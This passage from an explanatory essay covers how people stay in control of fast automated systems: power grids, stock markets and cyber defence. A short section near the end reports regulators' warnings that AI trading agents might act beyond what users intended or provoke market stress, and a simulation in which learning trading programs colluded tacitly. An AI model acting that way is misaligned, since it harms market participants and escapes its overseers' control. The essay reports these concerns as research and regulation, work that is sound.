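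Half an hour before the blackout, power flows on the Iberian grid began to oscillate, first from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to cut exports and reconnect lines, and the oscillations died away. But these steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Spanish operators had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits. ENTSO-E's briefing and POWER's summary of the final report, *Anatomy of a Blackout*, describe the rest of the sequence.

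| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW around this time |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
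| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic load shedding started as designed when the frequency fell, and Carbon Brief gives a low of 48 Hz at that stage. Load shedding is the right response to a simple shortage of power, but Bialek explains that in this case it also disconnected customers who were absorbing reactive power and again reduced the load on the lines, which pushed the voltage still higher. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have prevented the blackout, so the formula for falling frequency does not explain it.

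The manual reactors mattered. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and operators could not add the rest in time. They had to notice the change, choose reactors and switch them in within the 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the Granada disconnection. The panel's simulations showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. pv magazine reports that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied, so they could not easily have started earlier.

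Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), disputes the importance given to the reactors. It maintains that they worked correctly and that fixed equipment cannot replace the continuous control that conventional generators were supposed to provide. The panel did find that several generators delivered less than the rules required. On either account, automatic equipment had to absorb reactive power within seconds. The dispute is mostly about whose equipment should have done it, and in April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both the operator and power companies.

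According to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage automatically, but the grid operator left this capability largely unused. Portugal requires such plants to help control voltage automatically, and no generators there disconnected until Spain's cascade was well under way. Automatic control may have helped keep Portugal's generators connected, but they may also have stayed connected longer because the trouble began in Spain.

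After the blackout, Spain first automated voltage control at the generators. A rule change on 12 June 2025 allowed renewable plants to help control voltage, as Strategic Energy reported, and Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising them. POWER describes a recommendation that operators also replace manual switching of the reactors with automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a weaker version, that operators should analyse the problem in detail and consider a common European approach. Red Eléctrica says many of the recommendations are already in place or under way, but does not make clear whether its reactors are now switched automatically.

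Here, a change in one component did make a manual step beside it too slow. Solar and wind plants can change output within seconds, sometimes in response to prices, and the panel found that some of these changes affected voltage about as abruptly as switching a piece of equipment on or off. But much of the urgency came from the small margin between normal voltage and the level at which plants disconnect. Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in most of Europe, and some plants could disconnect at 435. The panel also recommended widening that margin and limiting how fast plants change their output, both of which would give people more time.

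### Data centres that disconnect themselves

The next case began with two automatic schemes that worked as intended. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a transmission line in Virginia, and relays disconnected the line. Most faults on overhead lines clear themselves, so automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, and each time the voltage in the surrounding area dipped for a few hundredths of a second.

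The area has many data centres, which switch to batteries when the voltage dips and normally return to grid power once it recovers. NERC found that some of the centres also had a scheme that counted dips. After three within about a minute, it moved the centre's whole load to backup power and kept it there until staff reconnected it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours. This was most of the roughly 1,500 MW that disconnected in all.

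Losing demand raises a grid's frequency and voltage, the opposite of what happens when a power station is lost. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching out capacitors, which produce reactive power. No customer lost power as a result, but grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of this much demand at once.

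NERC later warned that such reductions happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses" (quoted in Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC's remedies have been mostly about preparation, although so short a response time might seem to call for automatic dispatchers. Its first suggestions, issued in January 2025 and not binding, included studying how much demand a fault could remove and taking data centres into account when setting up automatic reconnection. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a similarly non-binding alert issued that May, urged network companies to model data centres' protection settings, test new sites before they open and install fault recorders. It also asked grid operators to set up direct communication with data centres for giving them instructions.

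A much larger event followed at 7:56 on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service and data centres disconnected in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW and raised the voltage, and the higher voltage set off a second wave of 1,099 MW. Total demand on PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or almost 4%. PJM's staff ordered power stations to reduce output and brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed by the standard.

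PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu called the data centres "too sensitive" and argued that they should have stayed connected through a fault that relays had cleared normally. On this view, the solution is to make an existing automatic device disconnect less readily. PJM had seen the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances, and had approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

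Binding rules for data centres are now close. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the federal energy regulator (FERC) issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), which gave NERC until 31 December to submit a first set. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October and, as drafted, cover computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first set does not specify which dips in voltage or frequency a data centre must stay connected through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

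### Why dispatchers remain

Relays have been disconnecting faulty lines without human approval for about a century, and control rooms still have dispatchers. This is strong evidence that automating a fast component doesn't have to eventually remove the people around it, however tight the coupling. In the nine-minute recovery in 2026, nobody had to react as fast as the data centres, because automatic controls and spare capacity kept the grid stable while people worked out what had happened. The 30-minute limit is also based on the assumption that the system can wait that long.

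Dispatchers also make decisions that depend on more than frequency and voltage, such as whether to cut exports, whether to pay an expensive station to start, or which customers should lose power if some must. A telephone call about a damaged line can change the decision. Some of this work could be automated, but neither the fast layers nor competition forces operators to do it. Red Eléctrica is the only transmission operator in Spain, so it loses no customers to a rival with a quicker control room. This lack of competition limits how far the grid's example applies to markets or armies.

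The arrangement fails when the reserve runs out before the slower layer acts. In Spain, the operators' response to the oscillations had used up some of the voltage margin, and the rest lasted less than 90 seconds. Ohio's operators had more time but did not know they needed to act. Once a cascade starts, operators cannot pause the grid to think, as a stock exchange can by halting trading, because switching everything off is the outcome they are trying to avoid.

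People therefore control the fastest events through the settings they choose beforehand. A relay that acts in 50 milliseconds is too fast for a dispatcher to overrule, but an engineer can decide months earlier at what voltage it should act. In Spain, the panel found that many of these settings were wrong. Plants disconnected below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and some lacked the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, while there is still time to find and correct a bad setting.

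## Stock markets: from automated orders to automated risk checks

Parts of a stock market now run faster than the relays on a power grid. Unlike a grid operator, an exchange has competitors and can halt trading. Competition should create more pressure to replace people with automation than there is on a grid, but the ability to halt trading should make replacing them less necessary.

A broker checks an investor's order for mistakes and sends it to an exchange, which matches it with an opposite order. Many of the orders waiting there come from market makers, firms that offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread, and have to cancel and replace their offers, or quotes, whenever the share's value changes. Regulators search the records for manipulation.

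### The New York trading floor

In 1975 a small investor's order took between several minutes and an hour to travel from a branch office to the floor of the exchange. Third Way's *The Need For Speed* quotes this estimate from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a trader who matched buyers with sellers. Specialists often gathered orders from the brokers around them and set one price for everybody. They also traded with their own firm's money to keep prices from jumping.

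*The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) describes how the exchange automated this work piece by piece.

| Date | What the exchange automated | What people on the floor still did |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Delivery of 100-share orders to the floor | Executed every trade |
| By 1984 | Delivery of larger orders and orders with a price limit | Executed every trade |
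| 2000 | Execution of orders with a price limit, up to 1,099 shares | Executed the rest and updated the best quotes |
| 2003 | Updating of the best quotes | Executed larger trades |
| 2006–07 | Execution of most orders, up to a million shares | Ran the opening and closing auctions, and trading after sharp price moves |

People on the exchange floor continued to execute many orders long after order entry was automated. The floor handled about 70% of the exchange's volume in 1990–91 and still handled about half in 1999, twenty-three years after the first electronic link. Its share began to fall noticeably in 2002, around the time the exchange started publishing its waiting orders to traders elsewhere, and was little more than 20% by June 2006.

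Automating quotes in 2003 affected the neighbouring step more quickly. Trading programs got faster feedback, and the exchange's message traffic grew. Hendershott found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that spreads also narrowed for the largest companies.

The last row of the table is the Hybrid Market, which the NYSE introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. The exchange gave three reasons. Some customers wanted speed more than the chance of a better price at auction, trading volume was growing, and a new SEC rule favoured fast markets. These reasons are, in order, competitive pressure, an expected capacity gap and a rule.

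Regulation NMS generally stopped an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, but only if a trader could get that best price automatically. An auction on the NYSE floor could take 30 seconds. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), which draws on years of observing the floor, concludes that the NYSE automated because the law forced it to, not because cheap matching software had become available. "Forced" is slightly too strong, because the rule allowed an exchange to stay slow but let its rivals ignore its prices. In September 2025, the SEC held a public round table that reopened the question of whether to keep this protection.

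Distrust of the specialists also played a part. In 2003 the SEC accused several of them of trading ahead of their customers, and their firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle with the exchange. When the NYSE sought an exemption from the new rule for its slower auctions, the SEC's chief economist opposed it, arguing that it would give specialists an unfair advantage. Some supporters of electronic trading wanted to remove the specialists whether or not they were too slow, much as the Manchester manufacturers wanted a spinning machine to replace workers who could strike.

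*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) reports that Hybrid cut the time to execute an ordinary order from ten seconds to less than one. Hybrid also widened spreads, because market makers more often traded with somebody better informed. Its effect on the quality of prices is less certain. The study's 2007 draft reported more short-lived volatility after the change, whereas the published version reports less noise in prices.

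Specialists fared badly under Hybrid, where they were supposed to hold auctions by hand while a computer matched orders. An auction requires everyone to wait until the specialist has found a price, but the computer kept trading. "The order walks away from you," one specialist told Beunza and Millo. Specialists had earlier dealt with this problem by freezing the electronic system for small orders while they finished an auction, but the SEC had treated this as misconduct. In January 2007 the specialist firm Van der Moolen cut 55 floor jobs, 30% of its US workforce, according to Finextra's *Nyse e-trading takes toll on floor specialists*.

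Automation did not stop the exchange from losing business either. Hybrid took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while rivals took about ten. The NYSE's market share fell from more than three-quarters to a third in four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). Three of its five trading rooms closed.

In November 2008 the exchange stopped having people and computers do the same job at the same time. It turned specialists into "designated market makers", who trade through algorithms during the day and no longer get an advance look at incoming orders. They still run some auctions by hand. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) lists when the exchange considered human interaction essential, including at the opening, at the close, for very large trades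 and when reopening after a halt. People could keep running the opening and closing auctions partly because the requirement for instant execution applied only in the hours between the two. These auctions had also become the specialists' main business, providing up to 70% of their income.

The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic and ran every auction electronically for two months before bringing the floor traders back. The market kept working without them, but *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch, found that spreads and pricing errors rose for NYSE shares relative to shares listed elsewhere, most of all around the auctions.

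### Why quotes have to cancel themselves

Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $100.00 and to sell 1,000 at $100.02. On an ordinary trade it earns half the spread, which is one cent a share, or $10. Then share-index futures jump in Chicago, and the share is now worth $100.10. Until the market maker cancels its offer, anybody can buy from it at $100.02 and gain 8 cents a share. If someone buys all 1,000, the market maker loses $80, which is its profit from eight ordinary trades.

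Now suppose nine other firms watch the same futures with equally fast programs. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the market maker's cancellation has a one-in-ten chance of arriving first. The market maker's expected loss is 0.9 × $80 = $72. If a person had to approve the cancellation, the market maker would lose the full $80 every time. Once rivals trade on stale quotes automatically, a market maker has to cancel automatically or stop quoting.

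Ordinary investors pay for the loss through wider spreads. A jump of this size puts the new value 9 cents from the middle of the old quotes. If four ordinary trades arrive for every such jump, the market maker breaks even when 4h = 0.9 × (9 − h), where h is half the spread in cents. This gives h = 1.65, a spread of about 3.3 cents instead of 2.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both follow the S&P 500. Their prices move together over longer periods, but the correlation breaks down at intervals of a millisecond, which gives fast traders an opening to buy whichever is briefly cheaper and sell the other. According to the Richmond Fed's summary of the study, the median opening lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a light, so people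 were already too slow in 2005. The profit from each opening did not shrink over the same years.

More speed cannot end such a race, because with N equally fast firms the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N, even if every firm doubles its speed. Physics set the response deadline on the X-29, but here the other traders set it, so a rule that slowed all of them equally would give everybody more time.

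### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then mostly recovered. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500.

Prices were already falling that afternoon amid worries about Greek debt. At 14:32 New York time, a fund management firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The firm set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. When the firm had made a sale of that size within the previous year, it had used both manual trading and programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more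 than five hours to sell.

The rule treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. The higher volume then made the program sell faster. In the 14 seconds after 14:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

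At 14:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause starts automatically when waiting orders would move the price beyond a preset range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, although the program went on selling until about 14:51. This is good evidence that the feedback did more damage than the sale. It is weaker evidence that the pause helped, because the price might have turned anyway. Five seconds was also too short for most people to decide anything, so if the pause helped, it was mainly by letting new buy orders arrive.

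A second collapse followed in individual shares, partly because many firms were waiting for people to decide whether to resume trading. They had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move. While they waited, few serious orders remained, and some sales went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

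Beunza and Millo point out that none of the cancelled trades took place on the NYSE's floor, while rivals without a floor had to cancel more than 15,000. When a price left a preset range, the NYSE switched that share from automatic trading to a slower auction run by a person. This supports keeping people for emergencies, but the comparison slightly overstates the floor's advantage. Other exchanges could ignore the NYSE's prices during the slowdown, so some of the orders it delayed may have gone to markets with fewer buyers and sellers and traded there at absurd prices.

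Kirilenko and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade to study the fastest traders, identifying 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. They concluded that these traders did not cause the crash. The traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days, trading large volumes and keeping small holdings. But a strategy that is harmless on a normal day can still add to a fall in prices when a large seller sets its pace by trading volume. Writers on military AI warn that this kind of unplanned interaction could cause a "flash war".

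### Knight Capital and the automatic risk check

Pressure for speed at first led some brokers to skip risk checks rather than automate them. Before 2010, these brokers let fast clients send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, because checking took time. The SEC proposed to ban this in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted the market access rule that November. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors or duplicates. No person could check each order as fast as clients wanted, so the SEC in effect required brokers to automate the check.

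Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, did not have adequate controls of this kind. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signalled to the function when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

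When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the fault, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff did not act on them. At the opening, senior staff saw unusual holdings building up in one account. The monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it, but it did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt,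 they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted holdings would have passed $2 million in under a second, so only a machine could have enforced the limit. A person watching a better screen could still have greatly reduced the loss by disconnecting the system after a minute or two.

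But Knight also had days in which a person could have prevented the failure. It began installing the code on 27 July, and the SEC found that a simple double-check by a second technician could have revealed the missed server. Knight therefore needed an automatic safeguard between the program and the exchange, where orders moved at machine speed, but not for the decision to install the program, which could wait for a colleague's review.

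Futures regulators were less prescriptive. In its 2013 *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, the CFTC asked which controls it should require after the shift from "human-centered trading venues" to automated ones. It proposed detailed rules in 2015, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

### Ways of slowing the fast part

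Markets have also tried to pause automated trading, most simply with trading halts, which, like a grid's relays, act at a preset threshold. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all US exchanges for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Five minutes is long enough for someone to find out whether news or a faulty program caused the move. The futures exchange's five-second pause was one of at least 77 that its system triggered in 2010, mostly in farm and energy contracts.

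Halts can make people sell sooner if they fear being locked in. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, and investors rushed to sell. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities suspended the system. The United States uses wider steps of 7%, 13% and 20%. Its 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, and an industry working group found no significant rush to sell ahead of it. The spacing of the thresholds probably matters a good deal.

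Price bands act earlier than a halt. Since 2013 US exchanges have refused trades outside a moving range around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands prevent penny trades like those of 2010 without stopping other trading.

The price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015. Before the stock market opened that morning, the E-mini fell 5%, reached its own limit and paused from 9:25 to 9:30, according to an SEC note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds during the day. Funds were hard to price while some of the shares they held were not trading, and several fell far below the value of their holdings. In June 2024, a fault in the software that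 published the bands let shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185.10. The NYSE cancelled the trades.

Speed bumps delay orders very briefly. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that holds them up for 350 microseconds. During that time, it can adjust certain waiting orders to the latest prices, so fast traders cannot trade against them at out-of-date prices. IEX has operated this way as an exchange since 2016, but handles only a few per cent of US share trading. The effects of a speed bump also depend on which orders it delays. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that some market makers' orders could avoid. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), found that this helped Alpha's market makers withdraw quotes before a large order reached them, and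 raised trading costs elsewhere.

Budish, Cramton and Shim favour a more thorough change, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and execute them together at one price. In the stale-quote example, a rival 0.1 milliseconds faster than the market maker could then profit from its speed only if the futures jumped in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, as they would in one jump out of a thousand. If several firms wanted the stale shares, they would also have to outbid one another, so the price would rise towards $100.10 and the market maker would keep most of the $80.

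There is fairly strong evidence that the race is costly. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) examined messages from the London Stock Exchange, including those that arrived too late. They found that each large share had about one race a minute and that races accounted for roughly a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

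There is much less evidence that batch auctions work when an exchange runs them all day. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. An exchange that adopts batches alone may lose traders to faster rivals, and some exchanges earn money from speed. The NYSE spent more than $500 million on automation, including a data centre in New Jersey where fast traders pay to place their computers beside the exchange's, so it has little reason to make that proximity worthless. Markets could technically run in steps of a tenth of a second, but competition among exchanges is the obstacle.

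### Surveillance, and the arrival of AI agents

Regulators automated surveillance because no staff could read all the orders. After the flash crash, the SEC and CFTC took nearly five months to publish their full findings. In 2012 the SEC told exchanges to build a single record of every order, cancellation and trade. Programs now search hundreds of billions of entries on an ordinary day and flag suspicious patterns, and investigators decide which to pursue. Investigators can take their time because penalties don't have to be imposed within milliseconds. On the day of the crash, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had placed large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel. Police arrested him in April 2015, almost five years later.

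People still decide what a fund should own, how much a program may lose, where to set the price bands and whether to cancel trades after an accident. As on the power grid, they work on a slower timescale than the machines. But most of the programs they supervised in 2010 followed rules written by people, and newer systems can learn their own rules.

Regulators' warnings have become more specific. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI systems trained on similar data might all sell at once. It also said a system might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents might act without a person's approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their chains of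 decisions could be hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop.

The evidence for some of these dangers still comes from simulations. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let programs learn to trade by trial and error in a model market. The programs learned to hold back from competing and earned higher profits, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Real markets have more participants and change faster, which may make such cooperation harder to learn.

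The market access rule applies to every order, so it already covers an AI agent that trades through an American broker. An automatic limit could stop an agent from repeating Knight's mistake, but it would not stop collusion, because each order could have a normal size and price. Investigators would have to detect collusion through surveillance, and they often have to show what a trader intended. In Sarao's case they had messages in which he asked a programmer for a function to cancel orders before anybody could trade with them, but there would be no such messages if an agent discovered the same tactic by trial and error.

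## Cyber defence: finding, fixing and installing at machine speed

People who defend computers have to keep pace with their attackers, because nobody can slow down criminals or hostile states the way a stock exchange can slow all its traders equally. Defence involves a chain of steps, usually handled by different people: discovering a flaw in a program or detecting an attack, judging how serious it is, writing a correction called a patch, testing it, and installing it on every machine that runs the program. For example, an outside researcher may report a flaw to the program's maintainers, who write the patch, and thousands of organisations then install it. In 2026 AI made finding flaws far faster, and the people responsible for the later steps are struggling to keep up.

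### Slammer: ten minutes to react, six months to prepare

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, began infecting machines that ran Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate it would grow about 130-fold while somebody spent a minute reading an alert. Growth slowed after about three minutes, when the worm's own traffic had clogged parts of the network, but within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled about every 37 minutes, according to CAIDA, a research centre that studies internet traffic.

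Paxson, Savage and colleagues concluded that Slammer, which spread in ten minutes, was too fast for any human response. Only an automatic defence could have stopped the worm once it was spreading, but administrators had had six months to protect their machines by installing a patch that Microsoft released in July 2002. Defenders who want to rely on people therefore need to install patches before an attack starts, and the time available for that has been shrinking.

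### Two contests without people

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has twice tested whether machines could find and fix flaws without human help. In the August 2016 final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, each of seven computers defended its own copies of the same programs and tried to break into its rivals' copies.

Under the rules, when a machine replaced a program with a patched version, that program was out of service for one round and scored nothing. In any other round, a program that worked properly earned two units if no rival broke in and one if a rival did, leaving aside the points for attacking others. Suppose n rounds remain and rivals would break into the unpatched program in a fraction p of them. Leaving it unpatched earns n(2 − p) units, and a perfect patch earns 2(n − 1). Patching is better only if np is greater than 2, so a machine should patch only if it expects break-ins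 in more than two of the remaining rounds. A patch that slowed the program or broke one of its functions lowered the score further.

The machines were deciding whether a fix was worth the interruption, a decision managers usually make. They could do this because DARPA had set a fixed penalty for downtime. A hospital has no such figure for an hour without patient records, and its managers may disagree about what it should be. The machines were also still weaker than human experts. Mayhem, the winner, came last in a contest against human teams later that week.

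Large language models had changed the field by August 2025, when DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. In the final they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 on each task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second.

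These totals combine seven systems, so no single one did as well. Each system's task also ended when it submitted a patch. Unlike the machines of 2016, these systems did not have to install the patch in a running service and lose points while the service restarted. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that machines can write patches, but it doesn't show that they should be allowed to install them.

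Outside the contest, the systems' owners again had to work with human maintainers. DARPA offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to find and fix flaws in important open-source software, and tracked how they worked with those maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by the time the scheme ended in March 2026.

### More flaws than people can check or fix

The following month Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they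 could find them.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, many of them dependent on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard, and a message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts a software security mailing list, contains some of the May figures. The May count of possible flaws includes only those found by Mythos Preview, while the November count includes those found by all of Anthropic's models.

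| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In those 23 weeks, the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports outstanding in November, even if no more arrived. The rates are approximate because Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release unannounced. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its November totals, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

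The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few patches there were. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures while withholding the details. Anthropic has since published the details of some flaws, following its policy of giving maintainers time to patch first. In May it had explained the low number of patches partly by saying that most reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

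Findings also queued before they reached maintainers. Six outside security firms reproduce the model's findings and judge how serious they are, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them. At least 28,000 others had been sent neither to a firm nor directly to a maintainer. Waiting also wastes some of the work. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

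Skipping the review leaves the maintainer to decide whether a report is genuine, though it may seem sensible when 94% of findings prove real. Anthropic skipped it for most of its reports, in some cases because maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to send its own more slowly. In effect, they were asking it to limit the automated step before theirs, which would not stop attackers from finding the same flaws with their own models.

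Organisations that fix their own code have coped better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product that uses another of its models to find flaws and propose fixes. Anthropic has an interest in that figure, but it is plausible that, as the company says, these customers were faster because they did not have to send a report to volunteers at another organisation and wait. If so, much of the delay in open-source software comes from this hand-off, and paying more maintainers could reduce it. AI can also write more of the patches, although maintainers then have to review them, as they do other AI-written code.

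### Deciding which fixes cannot wait

More patches mean more work for the people who install them. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November 2026 and more than 1,400 in October, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft partly attributes the increase to AI. Installation work has not grown tenfold, because Microsoft combines its Windows fixes into one monthly update, but a larger update changes more things that could break. Many organisations were already behind. Tenable, which sells tools for tracking flaws, cites a Verizon study in which the share of flaws that organisations fully fixed fell in 2025, from 38% the year before.

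Few of these flaws lead to known attacks. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, told Krebs that software makers and researchers had catalogued some 95,000 flaws during the year. The US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used had grown by only 217, about one for every 440 catalogued. Goettl recommends dealing with the listed flaws quickly and leaving the rest to the normal schedule. But the list includes only flaws that somebody has noticed being used in an attack, and nobody can be sure which flaw will join it next.

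Government rules now take a similar approach. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer low-risk ones. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists four criteria: whether a system faces the public internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. CISA's stated reason, quoted in Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026), is that AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws.

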